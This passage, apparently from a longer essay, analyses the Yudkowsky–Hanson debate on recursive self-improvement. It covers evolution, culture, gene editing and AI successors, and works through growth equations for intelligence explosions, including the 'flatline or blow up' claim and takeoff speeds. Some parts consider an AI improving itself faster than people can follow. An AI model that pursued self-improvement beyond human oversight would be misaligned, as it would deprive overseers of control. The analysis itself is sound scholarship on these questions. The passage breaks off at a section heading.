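Yudkowsky answered more fully in November in "Observing Optimization". He said it had not occurred to him to derive predictions about growth rates, because growth is a poor measure of optimisation. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy each day, it will replace the old kind, but with a fixed supply of prey the land will support about 9% fewer wolves. Anyone who counted wolves would conclude that evolution had gone backwards. Yudkowsky proposed measuring how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to have increased both this speed and the amount of genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations, but he offered no measurements.

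Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data. Yudkowsky said this depended on how precise a prediction he wanted to make. To forecast how fast an economy will double, he would need a close fit to the data, but he could answer some rough questions without one, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before there were any animals.

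He was right that numbers of organisms or people can be a bad guide to how well an optimiser works, and a list of early steps in the evolution of life is an odd place to look for the effects of human culture. But if growth rates cannot count against his claim that deep changes matter most, they cannot count in its favour either, and he had used the great epochs of life and history to illustrate it. The claim then rests mostly on the comparisons between minds.

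The three human transitions Hanson uses as evidence show, at most, how much a single deep change affects growth. They cannot show what happens when one deep change makes the next easier to find, which is what Yudkowsky expected of AI.

### Return paths of different lengths

How deep a change goes is separate from how long it takes to reach the optimiser. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three loops that all lead back to the AI doing the research but take very different amounts of time to do so.

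The shortest loop runs through software. For example, an AI finds a better training algorithm, and its developers use it to train the next AI, which then looks for further improvements. Forethought put the main delay at about three months, the time it took in early 2025 to train a new leading model. Some changes feed back sooner because developers can make them by adjusting an already trained model.

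A longer loop runs through chip design. After an AI designs a better chip, manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of chips before anyone can train an AI on them, which takes many months. In the longest loop, AI and robots make more chips by building more factories, which takes years. The robots would eventually do everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

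These delays matter a great deal if each round brings the same gain. Suppose each round makes AI 10% better and takes three months for software, a year for chip design and three years for factories. In six years, software goes through 24 rounds and improves AI nearly tenfold. Chip design goes through six rounds, for a gain of 77%, and factories go through two, for a gain of 21%. Each round of factory building would have to make AI about three times better to match software's gain over those six years.

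But the three loops may not produce equal gains. Forethought estimated roughly a 50% chance that the software loop could accelerate progress without help from the other two, compared with 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. These are rough guesses that leave out obstacles such as regulation. The figure for chip production is high because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, while software developers may run out of easy improvements. Forethought still expected the software loop to come first, because AI can do the work without handling anything physical, and because AI companies can study and automate their own research more easily than anyone else's. It also thought that the delays might shrink as AI improved the technology.

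Whether all three loops count as recursion depends on what people do with the results. A better training algorithm changes how the next AI thinks, so the software loop fits the definition easily. New chips could change the next AI just as deeply, even if they took a long time to arrive, if developers used them to train an AI with better ways of solving problems. But if developers only ran more copies of the AI they already had, the hardware loop would be a cycle rather than recursion, even if it greatly sped up AI research.

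## Evolution and minds that design minds

Yudkowsky thought that the history of life contained almost no recursion, even though evolution had produced minds and those minds had transformed the planet. He expected the first full case to come when minds began to design minds. In *True Sources of Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he remarked on how bizarre a human is, as "a mind that was not created by another mind". His argument has five premises:

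1. Natural selection shaped the human brain.
2. Human brains produced knowledge and tools.
3. Brains, knowledge and tools did not change how natural selection works.
4. Knowledge and tools did not change the brain's basic algorithms.
5. A mind that designs minds changes the algorithms that will do the next round of designing.

If all five are true, the chain from natural selection to tools has run in only one direction, and an AI that designs AIs would add a return path. Nobody in the debate seriously doubted that selection shaped the brain, or that brains produced knowledge and tools. The most persistent critic of the other claims was Tim Tyler, a commenter who also wrote about evolution and AI on his own website. He argued that brains had fed back into the making of brains for millions of years.

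### Brains that choose mates

Tyler's main example was sexual selection, in which competition for mates, including mate choice, affects which traits become common. An animal choosing a mate uses its brain to remember, compare and predict, and its choice affects which genes the next generation inherits. If early humans preferred clever partners, their brains helped to select the brains of their descendants, much as human choices have shaped dogs. Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* listed intelligent mate choice among several developments that had sped up the growth of intelligence.

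He added that brains can create the evidence they use to choose mates. A male weakened by parasites will struggle to perform a long courtship dance, so a female who demands such a dance learns something about a male's health, and perhaps about his genes.

Tyler also pointed to the Baldwin effect, by which a skill that animals learn can gradually become one they inherit. Suppose the birds on an island have to learn how to open a hard nut. Those that learn fastest eat best and leave the most offspring, so after many generations their descendants may hatch almost knowing how to do it. What each bird learns still dies with it, but selection for fast learners has changed the population's genes. Tyler accepted that this route was slow.

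One of his arguments was much weaker. In the comments on *True Sources of Disagreement*, he argued that minds help to create minds because parents without brains would not reproduce. Someone replied that parents without hearts would not reproduce either, and nobody thinks hearts design minds. That reply counts against this argument but not the one about mate choice. A woman's preference for a different kind of man might change her children's brains in the direction of that preference, while a slightly stronger heart would leave their brains much the same.

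Yudkowsky thought the claim about mate choice was silly. He imagined a cavewoman falling in love with a man because of a small mutation in his visual cortex, which did nothing useful yet but would make useful mutations possible later. No one chooses a mate for that reason. He argued that mate choice puts more pressure on some traits but leaves selection as short-sighted as before. It often makes matters worse by favouring traits that do not help an animal survive.

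This shows that the loop is a poor one, but not that there is no loop. By definition, a chain is recursive if its output changes an optimiser near its start, with or without foresight. Suppose a program makes random changes to its own search method and keeps any that help it find better changes. It cannot predict where its next improvement will come from, but its output still changes the optimiser. Mate choice also passes Yudkowsky's own test, which compares two versions of a system. If one group of early humans chose clever partners and another paired at random, the brains of the two groups would gradually diverge because of the choices made by brains in the first group.

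Some arithmetic shows what the loop would need to speed up. Suppose that in each generation women choose men who score ten points above average on some measure of ability, while the women who have children are average. The parents together average five points above the rest. If children inherit half of this advantage, each generation gains 2.5 points, or 125 points in fifty generations. The gain stays the same each generation because the women never get better at choosing. Now suppose that cleverer women are better judges of men, so that each point already gained adds 1% to the next gain. After fifty generations the total is about 244 points. Nobody knows whether early humans became better judges in this way, or by how much. The calculation also assumes that there are always men well above average to choose, which depends on new mutations that mate choice cannot provide.

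The choosers must also want intelligence. Another commenter, Ben Jones, recalled Richard Dawkins's account of birds whose females preferred long tails, until the males grew tails so long that they could barely fly. He thought a similar loop might exist for human brains, but its multiplication factor was certainly below one. Someone else pointed out that people might choose partners for being funny or seeming faithful, which is not the same as selecting for intelligence.

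Selection can still involve foresight, despite Yudkowsky's example of the cavewoman. A dog breeder can keep an unremarkable puppy because its grandchildren, crossed with another line, may turn out well. The breeder is planning several generations ahead, but can use only the variation that the dogs supply. Early humans lacked the knowledge to select this way and had no reason to try.

Yudkowsky and Tyler agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky had already said that sexual selection might have sped up the evolution of the human brain over the last few million years. This was a problem for another part of his argument, where he treated selection pressure on brains as roughly constant and concluded that better brains had not become harder to find. If the pressure had doubled while progress stayed the same, each improvement would have needed twice as much selection. By 2013 he had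 changed the premise. *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes selection pressures as probably increasing during human evolution.

### Changes to evolution itself

Natural selection repeats a cycle in which genes mutate, organisms reproduce and some leave more offspring than others. Brains alter the last step through mate choice, which helps determine who leaves more offspring. Other products of evolution have altered mutation and reproduction.

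Sexual reproduction is the clearest example. Suppose ten useful mutations appear in ten different members of a species that reproduces by copying itself. Their descendants compete, and if one family wins, the other nine mutations disappear unless they arise again in that family. In a sexual species, the families can interbreed, and all ten mutations can end up in the same descendants. Sex therefore changed how evolution combines useful mutations, as well as changing the organisms themselves.

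Evolution can also change the rate of mutation. Suppose a bacterium inherits a fault in its DNA repair machinery and mutates a hundred times as often as its neighbours. Most of the extra mutations do harm. But if one of them lets the bacterium survive an antibiotic, its descendants inherit both the fault and the resistance, because a dividing bacterium copies its whole genome. The fault can then spread along with a mutation it helped to cause. In a sexual species, the two genes would usually separate within a few generations, so a gene for faster mutation would spread much less this way.

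Biologists call changes of this kind the evolution of evolvability. *Intelligent design without a creator?*, an essay by the research project Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, uses the term in arguing that evolution can learn, contrary to the usual belief that it always tries random changes in the same way. The essay compares evolution with an artificial neural network, which learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between its parts according to which changes bring more reward. Genes are connected too, since many switch others on and off, and selection can change those connections.

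The Hox genes suggest why this could matter. Suppose an insect would run faster if all six legs were longer, but would stumble if only some of them were. If six separate genes set the six lengths, and each has one chance in 100,000 of the right mutation, the chance that all six mutate together is one in 10^30. If one gene affects every leg, the chance is one in 100,000. The mutations are still just as random, but more of them produce something that works.

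Whether this counts as a change to the optimiser depends on a distinction that Yudkowsky found hard to make. *Life's Story Continues* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the speed of an optimisation process by its resources, its efficiency and the optimisation slope, which is how many better designs lie close to the present one and how much better they are. A change to the slope makes good designs easier to reach without changing the process that searches for them.

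He expected extra resources, such as a larger population, to help evolution only modestly. He guessed that if most useful mutations bring small benefits and a few bring large ones (an exponential distribution), the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of the population. He said he had not done the mathematics, but it supports his guess under simple assumptions. The best of ten such mutations is on average about 2.9 times as good as a typical one, the best of 100 about 5.2 times and the best of 1,000 about 7.5 times. Suppose a better way of finding food lets a species grow a hundredfold, and its useful mutations rise from ten to 1,000 in each generation. The best one available is then only about 2.6 times as good as before, so the new way of feeding has a rather weak effect on evolution's search.

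Slope and efficiency are fairly easy to tell apart when an animal finds a new source of food, but harder to tell apart in the early history of life. Yudkowsky thought that cells mainly changed the slope, by keeping useful chemicals together and allowing them to specialise, and did not quite change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. But cells also made the genes inside them succeed or fail together, and he said that anyone who counted sex as a change to the optimiser should count cells as well. DNA was even harder to classify, because it made vast numbers of new designs possible, which affects the slope, and copied information more accurately, which affects the search itself. He wondered whether any sufficiently large change in what evolution could reach should count as a change to the optimiser, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. The ribosome and the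 Hox genes would probably count too under that rule.

A commenter, Johnicholas, asked how Yudkowsky knew what cells were for. Chemicals react faster when they stay close together, so the first cells might have spread simply because their chemistry was faster. Yudkowsky agreed that the immediate advantage was probably something like this. The wider effect on evolution was an accident, since selection does not plan ahead. A change can therefore spread for an ordinary reason even if it later alters how evolution works.

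For the same reason, he expected such changes to be rare. He argued that an improvement to evolution must also help the organisms that carry it within about two generations, or it will disappear before its larger benefits arrive. The fact that sex sped up evolution, however much it did so, therefore cannot by itself explain why sex evolved. He said evolution was known to have produced the wheel only three times, and he thought most good ideas for improving evolution would be more complicated than a wheel.

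The time limit is less strict than it sounds, because faster change sometimes helps almost at once. Parasites adapt to common types of host, so parents who produce unusual offspring may see more of them survive. One commenter argued that evolution therefore tends steadily towards greater evolvability, and Yudkowsky accepted that protection from parasites was a plausible explanation for sex. Another pointed to cone snails, which hunt with venom and have venom genes that mutate very quickly. The commenter presumed that the snails' own genes control this rate. If so, selection has sped up the search in the genes where new variants are most useful. No one knew how many more cases there might be.

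Biologists may also recognise some of these changes only later. Yudkowsky dismissed the arrival of complex single cells with a "so what". A later commenter, citing Lane and Martin (2010), pointed out that these cells contained mitochondria, which supplied enough energy to run a much larger genome. This gave evolution far more genetic material to act on and made animals possible. Goldenfeld and Woese (2010), in *Life is physics*, complained that biologists had still not dealt satisfactorily with the speed of evolution, because they treated evolution as a branch of population genetics. Without good measurements of that speed, it is hard to know which innovations changed it or by how much.

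The premise that nothing evolution produced has changed how selection works is therefore false. Yudkowsky did not quite hold that premise, since he called the process "almost entirely" protected and treated sex as the standard exception. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that such changes were rare and that none happened because something foresaw the benefit. By Hanson's dates, sexual reproduction appeared 2.7 billion years after the first cells.

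These changes also do not seem to have formed a sustained feedback loop, in which each improvement to evolution leads to another. If sex had made evolution easier to improve further, more improvements should have followed at shorter intervals. Yudkowsky thought this had barely happened between the first sexual animals and humans. The cone snails are a reason for caution, because small changes to mutation rates could have been common without leaving any trace in the fossils. Even if they were, natural selection still could not produce a complex design in an afternoon.

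### Culture and the growth of the brain

Culture is a more direct challenge to the claim that knowledge and tools left the brain unchanged, although the way it spreads seems to support Yudkowsky. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that languages, fashions and technology evolve in a way that looks like sped-up genetic evolution but "has really nothing to do with genetic evolution". People pass on culture by imitation and teaching, so it can change within a lifetime, and tools can improve while brains stay the same.

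But Dawkins also considered how culture might have helped the brain to grow. At the end of *Growing up in the universe* (Dawkins, 1991), his televised lectures for the Royal Institution, he discussed three possible causes of the brain's growth during human evolution: the ability to imagine events before they happen, language, and technology. Language and technology are products of brains, so either could have formed a loop with the brain. For example, a slightly better brain might allow a richer language, and people surrounded by richer speech would then gain more from a better brain.

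A World Socialist Web Site (2006) review of a later book by Dawkins reports that he thought some kind of positive feedback was probably involved. He compared it to the way advances in computer hardware and software drive each other. He speculated that larger brains might have led to new rituals or mating practices, which then favoured people with larger brains. The psychologist Susan Blackmore gave imitation a similar role. *The evolution of meme machines* (Blackmore, 2004) describes habits, skills and stories as memes, which people copy with variation and selection much as organisms copy genes. She argues that memes and the machinery that copies them evolved together, producing the large human brain and language. For example, once some people can make fire, those who are good at copying them have an advantage. As copying improves, more skills spread, and being good at copying becomes even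 more valuable.

If any of these accounts is right, culture fed back into the design of the brain. Brains produced skills, the skills changed which brains did best, and later generations inherited different brains. This would count as recursion under the definition, because it changed the brain's design as well as its knowledge and methods. Yudkowsky's guess about human origins, in which language led to politics and politics favoured cleverness, already included such feedback. He described it as a cascade because natural selection worked the same way throughout. But brains are optimisers too, and in his account their products helped to change them.

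The evidence for these accounts is much weaker than the evidence for sex or DNA. Dawkins presented his version as speculation, and rituals do not fossilise. Even if he was right, the loop was slow. The review puts the brain of late *Homo ergaster*, an early human species, at about 1,100 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,400 for people today. If the increase took a million years, with a new generation every 25 years, the brain grew by less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

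Yudkowsky's premise is better supported for the period since farming began, about 10,000 years ago. He allowed that natural selection might have continued to adjust people in small ways, such as making some populations more patient, but said this was nothing like the change from chimpanzees to humans. Some cultural changes have altered genes since then, as when many populations that kept dairy animals evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood. But this changed their diet rather than the way they think, and no one has shown a comparable redesign of the brain.

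A separate question is whether a brain that gains knowledge remains the same optimiser. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post gives the example of London taxi drivers, whose brains change physically as they memorise the city's streets but stay constant in Yudkowsky's sense. But learned knowledge often includes procedures. A child who learns long multiplication can then solve problems that the same brain could not solve before. One of Yudkowsky's commenters compared this with computers, which store programs in the same form as any other data, and asked whether knowledge and intelligence were really separate.

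If the optimiser is the person rather than the brain's basic design, education changes it enormously. Suppose a baby born to the first farmers grew up in a modern city. If human brains have stayed much the same, the child could learn calculus as well as anyone else, while its parents could not have solved the same problems in a lifetime. The difference would come entirely from culture. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the brain's basic design has not changed, but it also shows how much better people have become at solving problems without any such change.

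If the optimiser is the inherited brain, culture has barely changed it. Every child starts again with the same capacity to learn and spends years acquiring what earlier generations knew. People can copy knowledge to one another but not the brain's way of learning, as another commenter noted, whereas an AI might be able to copy both. If a person found a much better way to store memories, they could at most teach tricks that made use of it, while an AI could pass on the storage system itself. People can therefore become much better thinkers while their brains' learning rules stay fixed, but only within the limits of what those rules can absorb.

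### Editing the genes that build brains

Gene editing would take human design past this limit. During the debate, a commenter, Ian C., asked Yudkowsky whether a person who modified the genes that control how his brain develops would be doing the same kind of recursion as an AI, only with a longer cycle.

Yudkowsky replied that the returns would be slow. People know little about how genes affect brains, the brain is a messy starting point, and each round takes about 18 years because the children have to grow up. He still thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 could change society almost beyond imagination. Only about one person in 260 scores that high on the present scale. He said the change would be huge by human standards, but it would not be an intelligence explosion or the kind of feedback loop he meant.

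This does not quite settle Ian C.'s question. In the same answer, Yudkowsky called the process "this kind of recursion" and then said it was not his kind of loop. His reasons all concern its speed and the size of its gains, so they don't show that its structure is different. If geneticists use their brains to design better brains, and people with those brains become geneticists and do the same, the output of the chain has changed an optimiser at its start. That is recursion by the definition used here, however long it takes.

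Jones thought the 18-year delay mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed. If each generation gained 5% in insight, growth would still be exponential, and a handful of generations might be enough to produce machines that could take over the process. At that rate, ability would double in about 14 generations, or 256 years. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would probably follow this path if computers did not exist, but he expected computers and other technologies to overtake it long before ten more generations had passed.

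The philosopher David Pearce took gene editing more seriously as a route to greater intelligence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes people as organic robots who will improve themselves recursively by rewriting their own genetic source code. The comparison with software is inexact because most of the development that built a person's brain is over by the time they are old enough to edit genes. The largest changes would have to be made in embryos, so the people who benefit would not be the people who did the editing.

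"Self-improvement" must then mean that something larger than one person improves, such as a family line or a community of scientists. The return path therefore depends on what the children do. If parents edit their children's genes to make them more able, but the children all become musicians, nobody has improved the next round of gene editing.

### An AI that builds its successor

The same question arises for an AI that designs a separate, better AI and leaves itself unchanged. In 1965, Good described machines that design better machines, whereas Yudkowsky's example was usually a program that rewrites its own code. One of his commenters thought building a successor was the clearer way to imagine the process, because people have experience of building things but not of editing their own brains, and because an AI that had rewritten much of itself would in many ways be a new entity anyway.

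An AI that modifies itself and an AI that builds a successor can lead to further improvements equally quickly. Suppose an AI spends six months finding a search method that works twice as fast. In one laboratory, it installs the method in itself. In another, it writes a new program that has the method and all of the AI's knowledge, and the new program takes over the research. If the next improvement is as hard to find as the first, both laboratories find it three months later, so it would be odd to call only the first case recursive.

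Editing oneself and building a successor still differ in practice. An AI that edits itself may damage the abilities it needs to notice the mistake, while one that builds a successor can compare it with itself and keep working if the successor fails. A successor may also be slower to start, because it has to receive or relearn what the first AI knew. If both keep working, the laboratory has two AI researchers instead of a single improved one.

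A successor closes the loop only if it takes part in designing the next AI. An AI that designs an excellent program for diagnosing diseases has produced a better optimiser, but it hasn't changed how AIs are designed. "Self" is therefore best understood as whatever does the designing in each round, whether one program that changes or a series of programs, each replacing the last.

This reading of "self" also covers a series of parents and children, because each generation replaces the last. Yudkowsky therefore cannot dismiss Tyler's loop by objecting that a mother who chooses a clever mate improves her children's brains and not her own. The same objection would exclude an AI that builds its successor.

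It is better to base the contrast on what each mind can do to the next. Tyler came close to this when he accepted that past minds had mostly selected among the variations that nature supplied, and that intelligent design was the new element. Tyler's *A New Kind of Evolution* lists what engineers can do that Darwinian evolution could not: make changes deliberately, combine ideas from all over the world in one generation, and test designs in simulation before building them. He thought this had begun long ago, since people have designed machines for thousands of years, but for most of that time the machines were not minds.

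A cavewoman choosing a partner could pick only from the men she met. Her child inherited a random half of her partner's genes, regardless of which qualities she had admired in him, and it took about twenty years to see how the child turned out. An AI designing its successor could choose which part to improve, test a hundred versions of it and keep the best, all before the successor existed.

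## What closing the loop does to growth

A designer that can install an improvement within months will repeat its loop far more often than a family line can. Yudkowsky tried to express mathematically how this repetition affects growth. He began with an ordinary curve, y = F(t), in which the amount a process has produced, y, depends on how long it has been running, t. To make the process recursive, he replaced the curve with dy/dt = F(y), in which the rate of growth, dy/dt, depends on how much the process has already produced.

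If F(t) = At, where A is a constant, the original process grows linearly. The looped version is dy/dt = Ay, which gives exponential growth.

Replacing t with y needs a justification each time. Suppose a workshop makes two tools a year, so F gives the number of tools made in t years. Using the same formula to get the rate of production from the number of tools would mean that every tool the workshop owns makes two more tools a year, which is a separate claim about the tools.

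### Spending the interest and reinvesting it

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* introduces the idea through a conversation with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, and plans to spend the $500. He believes he has discovered recursion, because his past earnings have raised his future earnings. But his total earnings still grow linearly, reaching $100,500t after t years instead of $100,000t. After thirty years he has earned $3,015,000 instead of $3,000,000.

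His money fed back only once, when he bought the bond. He then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. That would add only about $2,200 over thirty years, and he would buy the same bond each year no matter how much he had earned.

Eventually the friend suggests starting with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvesting 80% of the interest. The equation becomes dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y, and its solution is y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t), where *e* is about 2.718. With continuous reinvestment, the bonds double in value roughly every 17 years and are worth about $332,000 after thirty years. If he reinvests once a year instead, they are worth about $324,000 after thirty years. If he reinvested only 0.1% of the interest, the loop would still exist, but doubling would take nearly 14,000 years.

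Reinvestment also leaves less to use at first. The friend could have spent $5,000 of interest in the first year, but he spends only $1,000, and his yearly spending does not reach $5,000 for about forty years. An AI that works on itself faces a similar choice, since it could have spent the time on something else.

### Researchers who run on the chips they design

Yudkowsky's second example uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He used the term loosely for computing power in general and assumed it doubles every 18 months. He then imagined that the researchers who design chips are copies of human minds, running as software on the chips their own factories make. The rest of the economy runs on the same chips, and robots speed up at the same rate. When chips become twice as fast, the researchers do a year of thinking and experimenting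 in six months.

How closing the loop affects Moore's law depends on whether chips improve with calendar time or with the time researchers spend working on them. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so both versions fit the historical record equally well. Yudkowsky preferred the second because researchers' work causes the improvements.

Let y be the total time the researchers have experienced, and t the time on the clock. In suitable units, the speed of their chips is e^y. The replacement is justified here because chip speed is the number of working hours the researchers fit into each hour on the clock, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y rises without limit, so the researchers would do an infinite amount of research before a definite date.

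With a doubling time of 18 months, that date comes after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. The first doubling takes 13 months, the second six and a half, the third a little over three, and so on. Without the feedback loop, chips would by then be only about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. In 2013 Yudkowsky got 36 months by adding 18, 9, 4.5 and so on. His total is longer because he had the researchers speed up only when each new generation of chips arrives, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

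None of this could literally happen, because known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. Ordinary chips erase information as they work, and each erasure must give off a minimum amount of heat, so infinitely many steps would take infinite energy. Factories would fall behind long before that. In the version with steps, the twenty-first doubling allows about 45 seconds to design a new chip, equip a factory and make enough chips to replace the old ones.

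Yudkowsky knew this and only wanted to show how a loop changes the shape of a curve. He also thought the physical limits were far off. His 2013 paper estimates that thought could run at least a million times as fast as in the brain without any exotic kind of computer. In the 26-month version, the researchers would reach that speed 68 seconds before the infinite point.

A temporary obstacle would also pass faster with the loop. *Sustained Strong Recursion* supposes that chip speeds would double steadily until 2020 and then stall for ten years. If the researchers had started at normal speed in 2008, they would be running 256 times as fast by the time of the stall, which would then last two weeks. This assumes that hard thinking would end the stall. If the researchers had to wait for a slow chemical process, they would experience the delay as 256 times longer.

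Hanson told Yudkowsky that the model was extremely stark and left out factors that even the simplest standard growth models include. One important omission is the size of the research staff. Moore's law held while chipmakers spent more and more on research, so a fixed staff might not have kept it going. In 2013 Yudkowsky acknowledged that Intel's research effort had grown exponentially, though more slowly than the computing power of its chips.

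Suppose chip speed doubles every 18 months while total research effort doubles every three years. Each doubling of effort then brings two doublings of speed, so speed rises with the square of effort. If a fixed staff runs on the chips it designs, and y is the total research it has done, then dy/dt = y², and y becomes infinite in finite time. If effort had to double every 18 months to keep chips on the same schedule, the equation would be dy/dt = y, and growth would be exponential. If effort had to double every year, growth would be slower than exponential. The result depends on the exponent *p* in dy/dt = y^p, which measures how strongly past results speed up the next ones.

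Yudkowsky's two examples also may not be recursive in his own sense. Bonds, like the Chicago pile, contain no optimiser, and faster chips add to the researchers' resources without changing how they search. Yudkowsky said that the chip example left out the interesting part of the problem, because it involved faster minds rather than smarter ones. The equation applies to any process whose output raises its own rate of growth, so a curve of this shape cannot show that an optimiser has changed how it searches.

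### Whether the loop always speeds things up

Yudkowsky told Hanson that folding a function back on itself does not always produce a sudden rise. If doubling the input less than doubles the output (sublinear returns), he said, the looped version will be slower than the original.

He did not work out an example, but the square root is easy to check. A process with F(t) = √t has produced 1 unit at t = 1 and 10 units at t = 100. The looped equation, dy/dt = √y, has the solution y = t²/4. (A process that starts at exactly zero could also stay there, so it needs a slight push to begin.) The looped process has produced only a quarter of a unit at t = 1, but it overtakes the original at about t = 2.5 and has produced 2,500 units at t = 100.

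His remark is therefore true of the early part of this curve and false of the rest. The looped process overtakes the square root because its rate of growth never falls. It therefore grows at least as fast as a straight line, and the square root eventually falls below any rising straight line. The remark does hold for the logarithm, which he also mentioned, if y starts below one, because the logarithm is negative there and the looped process shrinks. If he meant only that sublinear returns keep growth below exponential, he was right.

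### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in December 2008, writing that when a complicated chain of improvements feeds back into itself, "it should either flatline or blow up". In the first case, an AI makes a few improvements to itself and then finds no more. In the second, it improves so fast that people cannot keep up. He thought anything in between, which he called a soft takeoff, would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

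The equation dy/dt = y^p gives a simple test. The table shows how far y grows, starting from 1, for several values of *p*.

| Exponent p | y at t = 1 | y at t = 10 | y at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 36 | 2,601 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1,024 | about 26 billion |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | diverges at t = 10 | – |
| 2 | diverges at t = 1 | – | – |

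The exponent *p* has a threshold at one, like the multiplication factor in the Chicago pile. Above it, y reaches infinity in a finite time, while below it y keeps growing, but at a declining percentage rate. When *p* is 1/2, y grows at a rate of 100% per unit of time at the start, 17% at t = 10 and 2% at t = 100. Every value of *p* between zero and one behaves in much the same way, so growth can continue without reaching infinity in a finite time even if the exponent isn't finely chosen.

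Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models of AI research break this exponent down by adapting an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In these models, an AI that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same computers. Two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most one. Ideas also become harder to find, at a rate measured by β. The exponent is then 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth diverges. If the values are swapped, it is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

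One way Yudkowsky could answer the charge that he had ignored the middle is that by a soft takeoff he meant one slow enough for people to follow. The exponent alone does not determine whether growth is that slow, because the pace also depends on the unit of time. If the unit is a day, a process with an exponent of 1/2 grows 36-fold in ten days and about 34,000-fold in a year. If the unit is a century, 36-fold growth takes a thousand years. He explained that he meant an AI would be unlikely to improve at a pace that suits people, much as few places in the universe have a temperature that suits them.

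He had also said that no one could do the mathematics needed to predict the course of a takeoff. In *hard takeoff*, a commenter objects that someone who believes this should say "I don't know what will happen", and has no grounds for calling the middle outcome unlikely. The objection goes slightly too far, because ignorance can make a narrow range unlikely. Suppose a takeoff might last anything from a second to a thousand years, and each tenfold range of durations is equally likely. The chance that it lasts between one year and thirty is then about 14%, and the chance that it lasts between a month and a century is about 29%. Both are less likely than not, but neither is so unlikely that it would require an exact coincidence.

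Yudkowsky's other answer was that history makes the middle unlikely. He argued that steady natural selection had improved brains at a constant or slightly rising rate, and that human brains of constant design had produced exponential growth in technology. An AI would combine the two by using its abilities to improve its own design. In 2013 he described the result as "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that an AI either gets stuck without outside help or takes off. He allowed that some AIs on the border would improve slowly and steadily, but thought that the border need not be wide and that these AIs would be moving towards a breakthrough.

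The historical argument supports a weaker conclusion than this. If ability rises in direct proportion to the total effort put into improving it, as Yudkowsky thought it roughly had for brains, then letting ability supply the effort gives an exponent of one, which means exponential growth, exactly at the threshold. A small error in reading the fossil record would put the exponent above or below one.

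### Negative feedback and logarithmic returns

Phil Goetz, a frequent commenter on the posts, called "flatline or blow up" the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He said it was intuitively convincing only if the whole process contained no negative feedback, which he thought unlikely. He wanted to see equations with specific numbers before anyone called an explosion almost inevitable.

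Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example, other than diminishing returns. He offered one from human economies, where governments and bureaucracies expand in good times and hold growth back. But he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI would not remove any such obstacle. Goetz replied that more capable systems take on more complicated problems. A tribesman might expect good government to solve everything, but larger societies have problems that tribes never had. An AI that kept making itself more complex might likewise stay at the limit of what it could understand.

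The level at which negative feedback becomes strong matters a great deal. Ord suggests modelling the feedback as an extra term that is tiny at first and grows until it stops the process. For example, dy/dt = y² diverges at t = 1 if y starts at 1. Subtracting y³/1,000 prevents this, because growth falls to zero at y = 1,000. Starting from y = 1, the process still reaches half of that ceiling at about t = 1.005 and 99% of it at about t = 1.01. If the subtracted term were y³/2, y could never more than double. Goetz was right that the equation is incomplete without such a term, but the term prevents an explosion only if the ceiling is low. When another commenter pointed to theoretical limits on communication and learning, Yudkowsky replied that limits far above the human level would still leave room for everything he had predicted.

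Goetz also argued, more specifically, that people who keep studying one subject, such as how to cure cancer or make faster chips, get only logarithmic returns. Each equal step forward takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself should meet the same difficulty.

If he is right, closing the loop hardly helps. Yudkowsky later set out the strongest form of the argument, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". An AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gains log(w). It adds this gain to its effort and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later results barely increase.

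That version gives the AI a single batch of work, but letting it continue makes little difference. Suppose its ability is the logarithm of all the work it has done, and it works at a rate equal to its ability. It has already done 1,000 units of work. If it kept working at its initial rate, its ability would rise from 6.91 to 7.43 after 100 units of time. With the loop closed, its ability would reach 7.45.

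Yudkowsky replied that returns on intelligence have not been logarithmic in general. The human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not take ten times as long for each successive step towards modern humans. This is some evidence about brains, though it is weaker if selection for intelligence was getting stronger, which he accepted by 2013 was probable. His other example was chess, where giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, as Goetz would expect. But programmers had also found better methods. By Yudkowsky's figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using roughly a fifth of the computing power.

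The chess example is also complicated because, as Ord points out, a chess rating is itself the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player will beat another. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Whether returns on intelligence are logarithmic may therefore depend partly on the scale, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

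### Growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges

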